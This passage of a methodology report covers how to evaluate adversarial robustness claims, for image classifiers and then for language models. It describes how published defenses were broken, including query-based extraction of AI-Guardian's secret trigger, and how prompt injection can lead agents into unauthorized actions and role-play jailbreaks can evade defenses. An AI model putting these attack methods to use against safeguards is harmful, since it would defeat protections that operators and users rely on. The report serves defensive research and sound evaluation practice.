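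An example shows how the data alone can force such a choice. Each input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which matches the true class 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which leans toward the true class by 0.03 and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features lean toward the wrong class, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict.

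More recent results suggest that the trade-off on real images is smaller than the early figures implied. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained one network on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, as expected. But robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% when β was 3 and fell to 70.69% when β was 6, so raising β above 3 made the network worse on both measures.

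More training data, however, improved both measures. Wu and colleagues trained the network on the original CIFAR-10 images, then on mixtures of those images and artificial ones produced by a generative model. With only the original images, its clean accuracy was 77.16% and its robust accuracy was 56.85%. When 90% of the training images were artificial, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The apparent conflict between the two goals was therefore partly due to a shortage of data.

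These gains do not prove that defenses no longer reduce clean accuracy, because an undefended network might also benefit from the extra data. The normally trained network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10, a standard architecture. The most robust defended network with that architecture has a clean accuracy of 92.16%, 2.6 points lower than the normally trained network, even though its training data included 20 million additional synthetic images. To measure how much a defense reduces clean accuracy, a paper also has to report the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture and training data.

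Even then, accuracy on the standard test images can understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports a test of four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog but no adversarial perturbation. The normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks built to withstand ℓ∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of corruptions, such as blur and noise.

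### The best current pairs

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy. The table compares each top-ranked model with a competitor that has higher clean accuracy. It also gives the share of inputs that would have to be attacked before the top-ranked model became the better choice, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. The figures for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, are from April 2026. The other two rows are from May 2026.

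| Images and budget | Leader (clean / robust) | Competitor (clean / robust) | Leader is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 27% attacked |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% / 84.97% | 95.74% / 82.32% | 7% attacked |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 90% attacked |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% / 59.68% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 71% attacked |

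On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the competitor ranks third because its robust accuracy is 0.86 points lower than the leader's, although its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher. The leader would give more correct answers only if attackers altered at least nine inputs in ten. The competitor in three of the four rows is MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, one of them trained for robustness.

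Wu and colleagues report better pairs of clean and robust accuracy than any of the CIFAR leaders. Their largest network reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 97.00% and 86.06% under ℓ2, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the two ℓ∞ leaderboards did not include their models in April 2026, so these figures lack the leaderboard's independent check.

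The rows of the table are not comparable because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget and ImageNet has many more classes.

### The denominator

Two papers can report different percentages for the same attack on the same model. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly before an attack, and the attacker then fools it on 20 of those 80. The model still gets 60 images right, which is 60% of all test images but 75% of the images it originally got right. The attack success rate is 25% if the evaluator divides the 20 images that changed from right to wrong by the original 80, and 40% if the evaluator counts all 40 wrong answers among the 100.

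Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy over all test images, as does the formula in this report's first section. Other papers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement varies from paper to paper. The original evaluation of random resizing and padding, for example, excluded images that the model misclassified before any attack.

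Counting only those images can make a poor classifier look robust. Every image that survives the attack was correct to begin with, so

$$
\text{share of correct images that survive}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}},
$$

and a low clean accuracy raises the ratio. In 92nd place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a network whose designers made it easy to verify mathematically. It has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, so 73.0% of its correct answers survive. The model in eighth place has 95.23% and 68.06%, and only 71.5% of its correct answers survive. By this measure the 92nd model is the more robust, although the other is right more than twice as often both with and without an attack.

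Readers can convert between attack success rate and robust accuracy if the paper states clean accuracy and the denominator of the success rate. If clean accuracy is 85% and the attacker fools 30% of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. Without the clean accuracy, a 30% success rate could correspond to almost any robust accuracy below 70%.

### Defenses that refuse to answer

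Rejecting suspicious inputs can also hide a defense's mistakes. A defense that does this usually gives each input a suspicion score and rejects those that score above a threshold. With a stricter threshold, it rejects more adversarial examples but also more ordinary images.

The invented figures below are for a classifier that gets 95% of clean images right before anyone adds a detector.

| Threshold | Clean images rejected | Adversarial images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Correct answers over all clean images |
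|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 40% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Medium | 5% | 70% | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Strict | 30% | 98% | 98.6% | 69.0% |

With the strict threshold, users get a correct answer for only 69% of ordinary images instead of 95%. Yet a paper could truthfully report that the defense stops 98% of attacks and is 98.6% accurate on the images it accepts, which would suggest that the defense improved the classifier. The accuracy on accepted images rises because the detector tends to reject difficult images, which the classifier often gets wrong. Language models that refuse harmless requests raise the same problem.

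A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the tradeoff between rejecting adversarial inputs and rejecting clean ones at every threshold. It plots the share of clean inputs rejected on the horizontal axis and the share of adversarial inputs rejected on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, so the table gives the points (1%, 40%), (5%, 70%) and (30%, 98%). A useful detector's curve rises steeply at the left. A detector that rejected inputs at random would produce the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

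Carlini and colleagues suggest the curve to show how the rejection threshold lowers clean accuracy. The usual axes do not quite show this, because some rejected images would have been mislabeled anyway. A paper should therefore also report the share of all clean images that the model accepts and labels correctly at the paper's recommended threshold.

Readers also need to know how common attacks are before they can judge a point on the curve. Suppose attackers alter one image in 1,000, and a service uses the medium threshold. Of 100,000 images, the detector rejects 70 of the 100 adversarial ones and about 5,000 ordinary ones. Almost 99% of the rejected images are therefore ordinary. If a person has to look at every rejected image, the service may prefer the loose threshold.

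The values on the vertical axis depend on the attack. For the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the high-confidence attack described earlier gives the point (2%, 3%), which is almost on the diagonal, regardless of the designers' own curve. An attacker who knows the threshold can also search for images that score just below it, so designers have to repeat the adaptive attack for each threshold instead of scoring a fixed set of adversarial examples.

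Some ordinary inputs are noisy, like photographs taken in poor light. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can acceptably reject these inputs in some applications, but in others it must classify them correctly, even though it may reject adversarial examples. Designers who expect noisy inputs should report the rejection rate for them separately.

### Combining attacks image by image

An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. For example, a model might classify ten test images correctly when there is no attack, while attack 1 fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack 2 fools it on images 4 to 7. Its accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but it classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under both, so its robust accuracy is 30%.

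Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks that the evaluator ran. The figure to report is the mean over images of the minimum over attacks:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].
$$

The minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds on the image. The set of attacks should include the trivial one that changes nothing, so that images the model already gets wrong count as wrong. Carlini and colleagues call their version of this formula a "per-example attack success rate", but a minimum over attacks makes sense only if the quantity being minimized records correct answers, so the result is an accuracy.

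Taking the mean over images first and then the minimum over attacks gives the accuracy under the single most successful attack, which is 60% in the example. Readers cannot work out the combined accuracy from a table of separate results. It would have been 60% if both attacks had fooled the model on the same four images, and 20% if they had fooled it on entirely different ones.

Averaging over attacks is even worse, because a designer can improve the result by adding a useless attack. Adding a third attack that never succeeds raises the average accuracy in the example from 60% to 73%, even though the attacker has gained an option. Croce and colleagues cite averaging as a shortcoming of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

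AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the model still classifies correctly. In a demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images and two of the attacks, the model classified 46 images correctly at the start. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those, and the second on 1 of the remaining 27. That left 26 images, or 52% of the original 50. The software never tried the second attack on the 19 images where the first had succeeded, so the count of 1 in 27 does not show that the second attack is weak.

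Carlini and colleagues concede that accuracy under the most successful single attack is often very close to the combined figure, and in this demonstration the gap was only two points. They still prefer the combined figure, partly because it allows comparisons between defenses. Without it, a paper may report that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y, so readers can't tell which is better overall, especially if X is strong and Y is weak.

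A small difference can also change a ranking. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already robust network, had 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. An additional attack suited to its design reduced this to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. On CIFAR-100, another version fell from 44.78% to 42.25% and also lost first place.

### Accuracy at every budget

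The curve of accuracy against budget starts at clean accuracy and passes through robust accuracy at the claimed budget. Its other points matter to readers whose attackers differ from the ones in the paper. Consider two invented models:

| ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 94% | 78% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Model D | 88% | 75% | 58% | 41% | 26% |

If a paper reports only clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255, C looks better on both. But C fails almost completely just past that budget, while D declines gradually. A reader who isn't sure that attackers will stop at 8/255 has good reason to choose D. The curve also lets readers compare a defense claimed at 4/255 with one claimed at 8/255, if the images and the norm are the same.

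The shape of the curve is also a check on the attack. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack missed changes that it had found at a smaller budget. A CIFAR-10 curve that levels off at 40% is equally suspect, because of the gray-image limit. Athalye and colleagues treat an attack that fails on some images even with an unlimited budget as a sign that the defense hinders the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

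For attacks that work at one fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image, which avoids a full run for every point on the curve. The evaluator tries a middle budget, then a smaller one if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed. Searching the 127 whole brightness levels below 0.5 this way takes seven runs per image instead of 127. If the evaluator uses several attacks, the curve should use the smallest budget at which any of them succeeded on each image.

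### Which attacks, with which settings

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks used to measure it, so a reader comparing two papers has to know which attacks each one ran. A 2020 paper reported a robust accuracy of 58% for its CIFAR-10 defense. According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%. If another paper had reported 55% under AutoAttack, its defense would have looked worse than this one, even though it was more accurate under the same attacks.

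A robustness claim needs to include the attack's settings as well as its name, because a single setting can change the measured accuracy. The k-winners-take-all defense kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a query-based attack that searches from a random starting point. When Croce and colleagues increased that attack's starts from 1 to 30, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Carlini and colleagues write that settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude.

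Wu and colleagues report results from two attacks that readers could easily confuse. To save computing time, they tested their mixtures of training data with PGD-40, a simpler attack than the AutoAttack they used in their other tests. The network reached up to 73.77% robust accuracy under PGD-40, while the same type of network, trained for twice as long, reached only about 71% under AutoAttack. The column of PGD-40 results is labeled "AA", the paper's abbreviation for AutoAttack, so a reader could miss the change of attack and conclude that longer training had made the network less robust.

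Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report both the attack settings and how they chose them. Readers can then tell whether the authors tuned the attack to their own defense or used the software's default values. Authors need not give full results for every attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully adapted to the defense, to a "massive table" of similar, unadapted ones.

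## Releasing code and trained models

Outsiders need the defense itself, as well as a description of the attacks, to repeat the designers' tests or run better ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release the complete source code, the exact model they evaluated, an installation guide, and a one-line script that runs the full defense.

Even a careful evaluation can contain a subtle error that invalidates its results. Carlini and colleagues regard releasing code and trained models as one of the most useful ways to make sure someone eventually finds the error.

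### Rebuilding a defense from its description

Many conferences limit papers to about eight pages, which makes it hard to specify every detail of a defense. Carlini and colleagues treat the source code as "the definitive reference for the algorithm".

A short description of a defense can leave out details that matter when attacking it. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, randomly switches off neurons and scales up the rest, and a programmer could write a version from that description. But when Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through it, division by numbers very close to zero made the gradients too large to use. They had to fix this before their attack worked. An evaluator who missed the problem would have seen the attack fail and might have credited the defense.

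Athalye and colleagues had complete source code for only four of the nine defenses they studied. According to a footnote in the 2019 guidelines, re-implementing defenses took them five times as long as evaluating the results.

When others rebuild a defense, its designers can also dispute the result by saying that the copy differs from the original. Athalye and colleagues answered this objection for thermometer encoding by reproducing the designers' own 80% figure before running a better attack. For PixelDefend, they used PixelCNN++, a later version of the generative model described in the paper, because a trained copy was available. The 9% accuracy they measured is therefore for a close variant of the published defense. They released their re-implementations so that readers could judge such differences.

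### Why the exact weights matter

Releasing code without the trained model leaves a similar gap. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so running the same program twice gives two different networks. Fixing the random choices may not make the networks identical, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding.

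Suppose a paper claims 60% robust accuracy. An outsider retrains the model and measures 57% with the paper's own attack and 54% with a new attack. Retraining may account for three of the six points lost, and the designers could argue that the outsider trained the model badly. If the outsider had used the original weights, any accuracy below 60% would have refuted the claim.

Carlini and colleagues add that some researchers lack the resources to train a large model. They also warn against releasing a different model from the one in the paper, because others then cannot compare new results exactly with the published ones.

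### What the script is for

Designers write their evaluation code to process thousands of images quickly, and the code often mixes the defense with the attacks and record-keeping. An outsider starting to examine the defense needs simpler code, even if it is slower, that takes one image and returns the defense's output.

Releasing a script that runs the whole defense matters most when the defense has several parts. If it filters the image, classifies it and then runs a detector, an outside attacker needs to know the order of the steps, the pixel scale and the detector's threshold. Someone who leaves out the filter by mistake is attacking a different system. The two sides can also use the script to settle a dispute about a particular altered image, which counts against the defense if it is within the perturbation budget and the script returns a wrong label.

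### AI-Guardian, 2023

Two papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, show what released code can and cannot do. The first is by Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, who defend a classifier by planting a backdoor in it on purpose. Every input first goes through a secret transformation,

$$
t(x)=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot Z,
$$

where the mask $M$ consists of zeros and ones and selects which pixels to keep, and $Z$ is a pattern that fills in the others. The designers train the network $f$ to give an ordinary image its true label $y$ but to give the transformed image a different label $P(y)$, according to a secret reshuffling $P$ of the classes. The defended model reverses the reshuffling:

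$$
g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).
$$

An attacker may know $f$ completely and query $g$, but does not know $M$, $Z$ or $P$. The backdoor is meant to override any alteration the attacker has prepared against $f$. Zhu and colleagues report that it cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9%. They acknowledge that the trigger has to stay secret and that they have no theoretical guarantee.

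The published graphs already showed that something was wrong. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points to a claimed attack success rate of about 30% when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a limit of 1 can already replace any image with any other. Carlini's earlier attack paper, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), gives the limit as 2.0, which is also larger than any possible change.

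Carlini found other warning signs in the same paper. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0, although the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Zhu and colleagues also reported that attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. In 2023, Carlini called this exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle classify images by their edges. In the 2024 post, he called it impossible. The earlier wording is more accurate, but the result is still not believable for handwritten digits, which are almost entirely in the center.

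His attack recovers the three secrets one after another. To find the mask, he queries the defended model with a black image and then with images that have a single white pixel. If the output doesn't change, the mask hides that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries. To find the reshuffling, he uses only the public network and looks for the wrong label that is easiest to reach from each class. He then reuses the earlier queries and adjusts a trial pattern until a copy of the defense gives the same outputs as the real one.

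Zhu and colleagues reported that existing tools for detecting backdoors and reconstructing training inputs could not recover the trigger. Those tools were not designed for this defense, and according to Carlini, the paper never tried to extract the secret by querying the model. AI-Guardian fails this extraction test, which was discussed earlier.

Before he had the designers' code, Carlini had GPT-4, which wrote all the code for the attack, re-implement the defense from the paper's description. On 100 models he trained himself, the attack reached the chosen wrong label more than 90% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. After the designers supplied their code, he ran the attack on their official models at the original paper's budget of 0.25. It reached the chosen label 92% of the time and again reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

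The first set of experiments was good evidence that the idea behind AI-Guardian does not work. The second refuted the published claim because it used the published models. Re-implementing a defense may take much less work with language models than it did in 2018, but designers can still object that the re-implementation differs from the original.

### Sabre, 2024

A year later the same conference accepted another defense with impossible results. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposes filtering adversarial noise out of an input and reconstructing it before classification. Carlini writes that the paper claims over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where the gray-image limit is about 10%. His attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), also reports clear signs of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients can make an attack fail even though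 the model isn't robust.

One row of results in the Sabre paper also reports 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defense removes noise from the inputs, which makes the model more accurate. This could explain why the model did better on the altered images, but robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the attacks behind the 94% figure were less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

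Diallo and Patras had released their code, and Carlini found the cause in it. Their evaluation of Sabre misused Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for attacking defenses with steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. With BPDA, the evaluator runs such a step normally to get the model's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. The Sabre evaluation applied BPDA to the filter, so the attacks followed a poor approximation when the true gradient would have worked. Carlini removed BPDA from one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

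Carlini's edited code still tests the designer's defense, because the edit corrects only the attack: BPDA affects the gradient and nothing else. The defended model gives each image the same label before and after the edit, so images found with the edited code also fool the original.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first release had been incomplete and published a second version. This version added a component that rounds pixel values, which the paper had not described. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the evaluation needed BPDA for this component but did not use it. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and reports that he broke this version too.

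In the line of code that Carlini quotes, the new component rounds each pixel value to a whole number or to one decimal place, depending on a setting that appears to be the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.3, it rounds to whole numbers. A black pixel that the attacker has raised from 0 to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 goes back to 1. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so this rounding could undo many of the attacker's changes.

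That makes it harder to accept the designers' reason for leaving the component out. They told Carlini that such details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper had no room for them. He replies that the paper should have described the component if it is necessary, and that if it is not, the defense should be secure without it. He had reduced the version without it to 0%.

Diallo and Patras then said the second version needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for the code or a description of the change, and also contacted the conference's program chairs. He got neither, and published his account on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent a third version, which Carlini broke by disabling a single line of code. The patch for this version was roughly 300 lines long, and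 the paper again did not mention its changes.

Most of what is publicly known about the exchange comes from Carlini, who was openly frustrated when he wrote about it. Readers can check the first two attacks without relying on his account of the emails, because he printed the lines of code he changed.

### What release did and did not do

In both cases, access to the code let an outsider demonstrate what had only been suspected. The impossible figures proved that the Sabre evaluation was wrong, but they did not show where the error was or what the true accuracy might be. A badly tested defense can still work to some extent. With the code, Carlini found the faulty line and measured an accuracy of 0%.

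Releasing code did not stop the conference from accepting either paper. Reviewers could have seen the problem without running any code, because a graph showed a budget of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini suggests that the reviewers either lacked the knowledge to assess these papers or had too little time, and he guesses that people underestimate how hard such defenses are to build. Requiring code submission is therefore unlikely to help unless someone with the right expertise examines the code.

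Published code makes defenses easier to check, but researchers still get little reward for checking them after publication. Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could have broken these defenses, yet he had to do it himself both times. He offered to buy dinner for the next person to break a defense from one of four top security conferences before he did.

### A claim needs a fixed defense

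The evasive designer described earlier narrowed the set of attackers $A$ after every successful attack. The Sabre episode is similar, except that the model $f$ changes while $A$ can stay the same. If designers may answer each attack with a new version and still call it the defense from the paper, no experiment can refute the claim. A testable claim therefore has to fix the model and all the steps around it, as well as the threat model and the accuracy.

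Designers may repair a defense, but to do so honestly they must withdraw the claim about the old version, describe what changed, and make a new claim about the new version. The new claim needs new tests, because the old attack may fail on the new version for trivial reasons. Sabre's rounding step, for example, blocked the gradient that the earlier attack had used. Athalye and colleagues write that once a defense changes, an adaptive attack is one that takes the changed defense into account.

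They compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, the data researchers hold back to measure a finished model. If a researcher keeps adjusting a model until it does well on the test set, the score is no longer evidence of how the model will do on new data. Similarly, a designer who patches a defense until one attack fails has learned mostly about that attack.

Settings are part of the defense too. If Sabre's designers changed the rounding precision together with the attacker's budget, different points on their accuracy curve may describe different defenses. Nobody knows which budget an attacker will choose, so the designer has to pick one setting and report the whole curve for that setting. Carlini makes a related complaint that AI-Guardian's designers never defined the set of possible secret patterns and advised users to "try different patterns". Two users following this advice could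 end up with defenses of very different strength, and an evaluator would not know how to choose a typical one to test.

If authors name the exact revision of the code and publish a checksum of the weights file, later readers can tell whether a new result concerns the defense in the paper. A checksum is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.

### Attack code can be wrong too

Errors in evaluation code can also make a defense look worse than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examines an attack on a defense that Fort designed with Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The defense combines predictions from several resolutions of an image. The attackers meant to change no pixel by more than 8/255, but because of an error in their implementation, some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the intended limit.

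That is about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than an attacker needs to turn any image solid gray, so altered images like these don't count toward a break. Fort reports that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" once the attack stays within its limit, but he is a designer of the defense and has an interest in that conclusion, and the phrase is too vague to test. The size of the changes is easier to verify, because anyone with the original and altered images can subtract one from the other and find the largest difference.

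Under the 2019 checklist, researchers who develop a new attack should release its source code and test it on defenses that others have already broken and on deliberately vulnerable models. These tests catch attacks that are too weak, but the evaluator must also check that every altered image is within the perturbation budget before counting it as a success.

### Reasons to withhold, and partial substitutes

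Some designers have good reasons not to release everything. A company may have spent a lot to train a model that competitors could copy. Someone could use a powerful model to do harm, and its developer can't take back published weights. Preparing research code for others to use also takes time and can introduce new mistakes, which is why Carlini did not blame Sabre's designers for the first bug in its public release.

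Another reason for withholding a model is that the defense depends on a secret. AI-Guardian's designers argued that attackers would have to break into the server to obtain the trigger. Whether secrecy justifies withholding the model depends on the robustness claim. If designers claim robustness against attackers who know the weights, they cannot also argue that publishing the weights would make the defense fail. If they claim robustness only against attackers without the weights, publishing them would break that assumption. They can still release the code and a second model trained the same way with different secrets. Carlini's own 100 copies of AI-Guardian served much the same purpose, and the attack that worked on them also worked on the official models.

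Query access is the most common substitute for releasing weights. A successful attack through queries refutes even a white-box claim, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of robustness, since the outsider could not use the model's gradients. How much an outsider learns depends on what each query returns. Carlini's search for AI-Guardian's mask relied on seeing whether any class score changed, and would have been harder if the model had returned only labels. Outsiders also need access to a fixed version of the model, because a company can change the model behind a service without telling anyone.

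A company that won't publish its weights can give them to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can then run white-box attacks, but other researchers have to trust the result. They therefore need to know which version the evaluator tested, how long the testing lasted, and whether the company could block an unfavorable report.

Designers who can't release the model or offer query access can still publish the altered images from their tests. Readers can then check the budget, as in Fort's 2025 case, and try the same images on other models, but they can't find out from the images whether a better attack would have succeeded.

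## Applying the requirements to language models

Companies also make robustness claims about the chatbots and AI assistants they release, and the 2019 requirements apply to those claims with some adaptation. A language model writes free text, so its output is rarely just right or wrong, and its attackers aren't limited to making small changes to a photograph.

Researchers study two main kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, such as by explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, language models that can act through tools. An agent that follows a planted instruction may delete its user's files or send private data to a stranger.

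| Requirement | Image classifier | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | An answer that a judge rates as harmful | An action that the user did not authorize |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, training data, defense | Also the developer's hidden instructions and any filters | Also the user's task and the agent's tools |
| Permitted changes | Pixel values within a budget | Any text, within a stated number of turns and attempts | Any text in stated channels, such as incoming email |
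| Performance without an attack | Clean accuracy | Quality of ordinary answers, share of harmless requests refused | Share of ordinary tasks completed |
| Performance under attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, share of the user's tasks still completed |

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers disagree about when a jailbreak has succeeded. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates published for the attacks they re-used, partly because no standard definition of success exists. Some studies count every answer that is not an explicit refusal as a success. Others require a real attempt to respond, or an answer that fulfills the harmful request.

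Suppose a model receives 100 jailbreak prompts. It refuses 40, gives vague or irrelevant replies to 25, answers 20 incorrectly, and gives usable answers to 15. The attack success rate is 60% if every non-refusal counts as a success, 35% if vague and irrelevant replies are excluded, and 15% if only usable answers count.

Whether a prompt injection has succeeded depends on what the user asked the agent to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that tells its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the agent sends the report when the user asked for a summary of the document, the injection has succeeded, but sending it is correct if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A threat model for an agent therefore has to state the user's task, which sources the system trusts, and what the attacker can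 write.

Some designers define the goal formally. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, present a defense that checks each prompt before the user sees the model's answer. Their attacker tries to reach

$$
\sup_{Q}\;\Pr\big[\mathrm{DEF}(Q)=\text{pass}\;\text{ and }\;\mathrm{JUDGE}(R)=\text{harmful}\big],
$$

where $Q$ is a prompt, $R$ is the model's response, and sup stands for the highest probability that any prompt can achieve. The two conditions resemble those for an image classifier with a detector.

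This formula sets a very demanding standard, because its value is close to 1 if a single prompt reliably gets one harmful answer past the defense. Yin and colleagues report averages over fixed sets of prompts. On one set of jailbreaks, for example, their defense reduced the success rate from 29.3% to 10.0%. The most effective prompt must succeed at least as often as the average, so the formula's value is at least about 10% and may be far higher. Readers can easily mistake such an average for a measurement of the worst case.

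### Attackers without a distance limit

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let an attacker submit any text to a language model. Limiting the attacker to small changes to an existing text would poorly represent what users can do. One added word can reverse the meaning of a request, and a user can make the same request in a single sentence or a ten-page story.

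Without a distance between inputs, designers can't compare two defenses at the same budget or plot attack success against the size of the change, as they can for images. They also have no equivalent of the gray-image limit, which can be used to identify impossible claims without running an attack.

Trivial attacks are also harder to exclude for language models. A user can type a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but teaches the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks, whereas for images the perturbation set defines which inputs are allowed.

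A failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. For images, automated searches that follow the gradient find adversarial inputs more reliably than people do. Gradients are less useful for text because it consists of separate words and word fragments, and according to Rando and colleagues, people still find more effective adversarial inputs than programs do.

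An attacker may also be able to change a language model itself. Threat models for image classifiers rule out retraining, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. But someone who retrains a language model to get dangerous information from it doesn't care whether this damages its other abilities. A robustness claim for a model with public weights should therefore state whether it covers attackers who retrain the model.

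Designers can bring back an exact limit by restricting the form of the attack. Erase-and-Check, one of six defenses that Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited, assumes that the attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds at most $d$ tokens (words or word fragments) to the end:

$$
S_d(P)=\{P+\alpha : |\alpha|\le d\}.
$$

The defense removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to $d$ of them, and a filter examines every shortened version. If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is the bare request $P$, so the defense provably detects the altered prompt at least as often as the filter detects bare harmful requests.

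Pratap and colleagues tested the defense with public jailbreaks that read as ordinary prose, such as role-play. The harmful meaning in these prompts runs through the whole text, so removing an ending of any length would not expose it. The attack success rate stayed exactly the same however many tokens the defense removed. The proof is still correct, because these prompts lie outside $S_d(P)$.

The same audit shows how outsiders can test a defense whose designers never wrote down a threat model. Pratap and colleagues inferred each defense's assumptions and predicted what the data would look like if those assumptions were false. One filter, which relies on jailbreaks being statistically unusual text, flagged none of the jailbreaks in 3,000 test records. The attacker in the audit doesn't know which defense is in place. That is reasonable in an attack paper, but surviving the audit would be little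 evidence that a defense could withstand an attacker who did know.

Rando and colleagues mention a more optimistic view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a classifier has to be able to give every label in the right circumstances, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior in all circumstances. They recommend that each paper state whether it investigates a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. For security work, they consider a loosely defined goal acceptable when the harm is clear. For scientific work, they prefer small, formally defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

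### Judges that make mistakes

Anyone can check whether a classifier's label matches the true one, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgment. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues identify three problems with this practice. Judges are less accurate than people, and many count every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so a successful attack may look like a failure. The third problem is that a defense may work much like the judge that evaluates it.

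As an example of the last problem, suppose an undefended model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 attacks, and the judge detects half of them. A designer adds a filter that uses the same judge to block harmful answers. It blocks 10, and the other 10 reach the attacker. The judge misses those 10 again during evaluation, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% instead of 10%.

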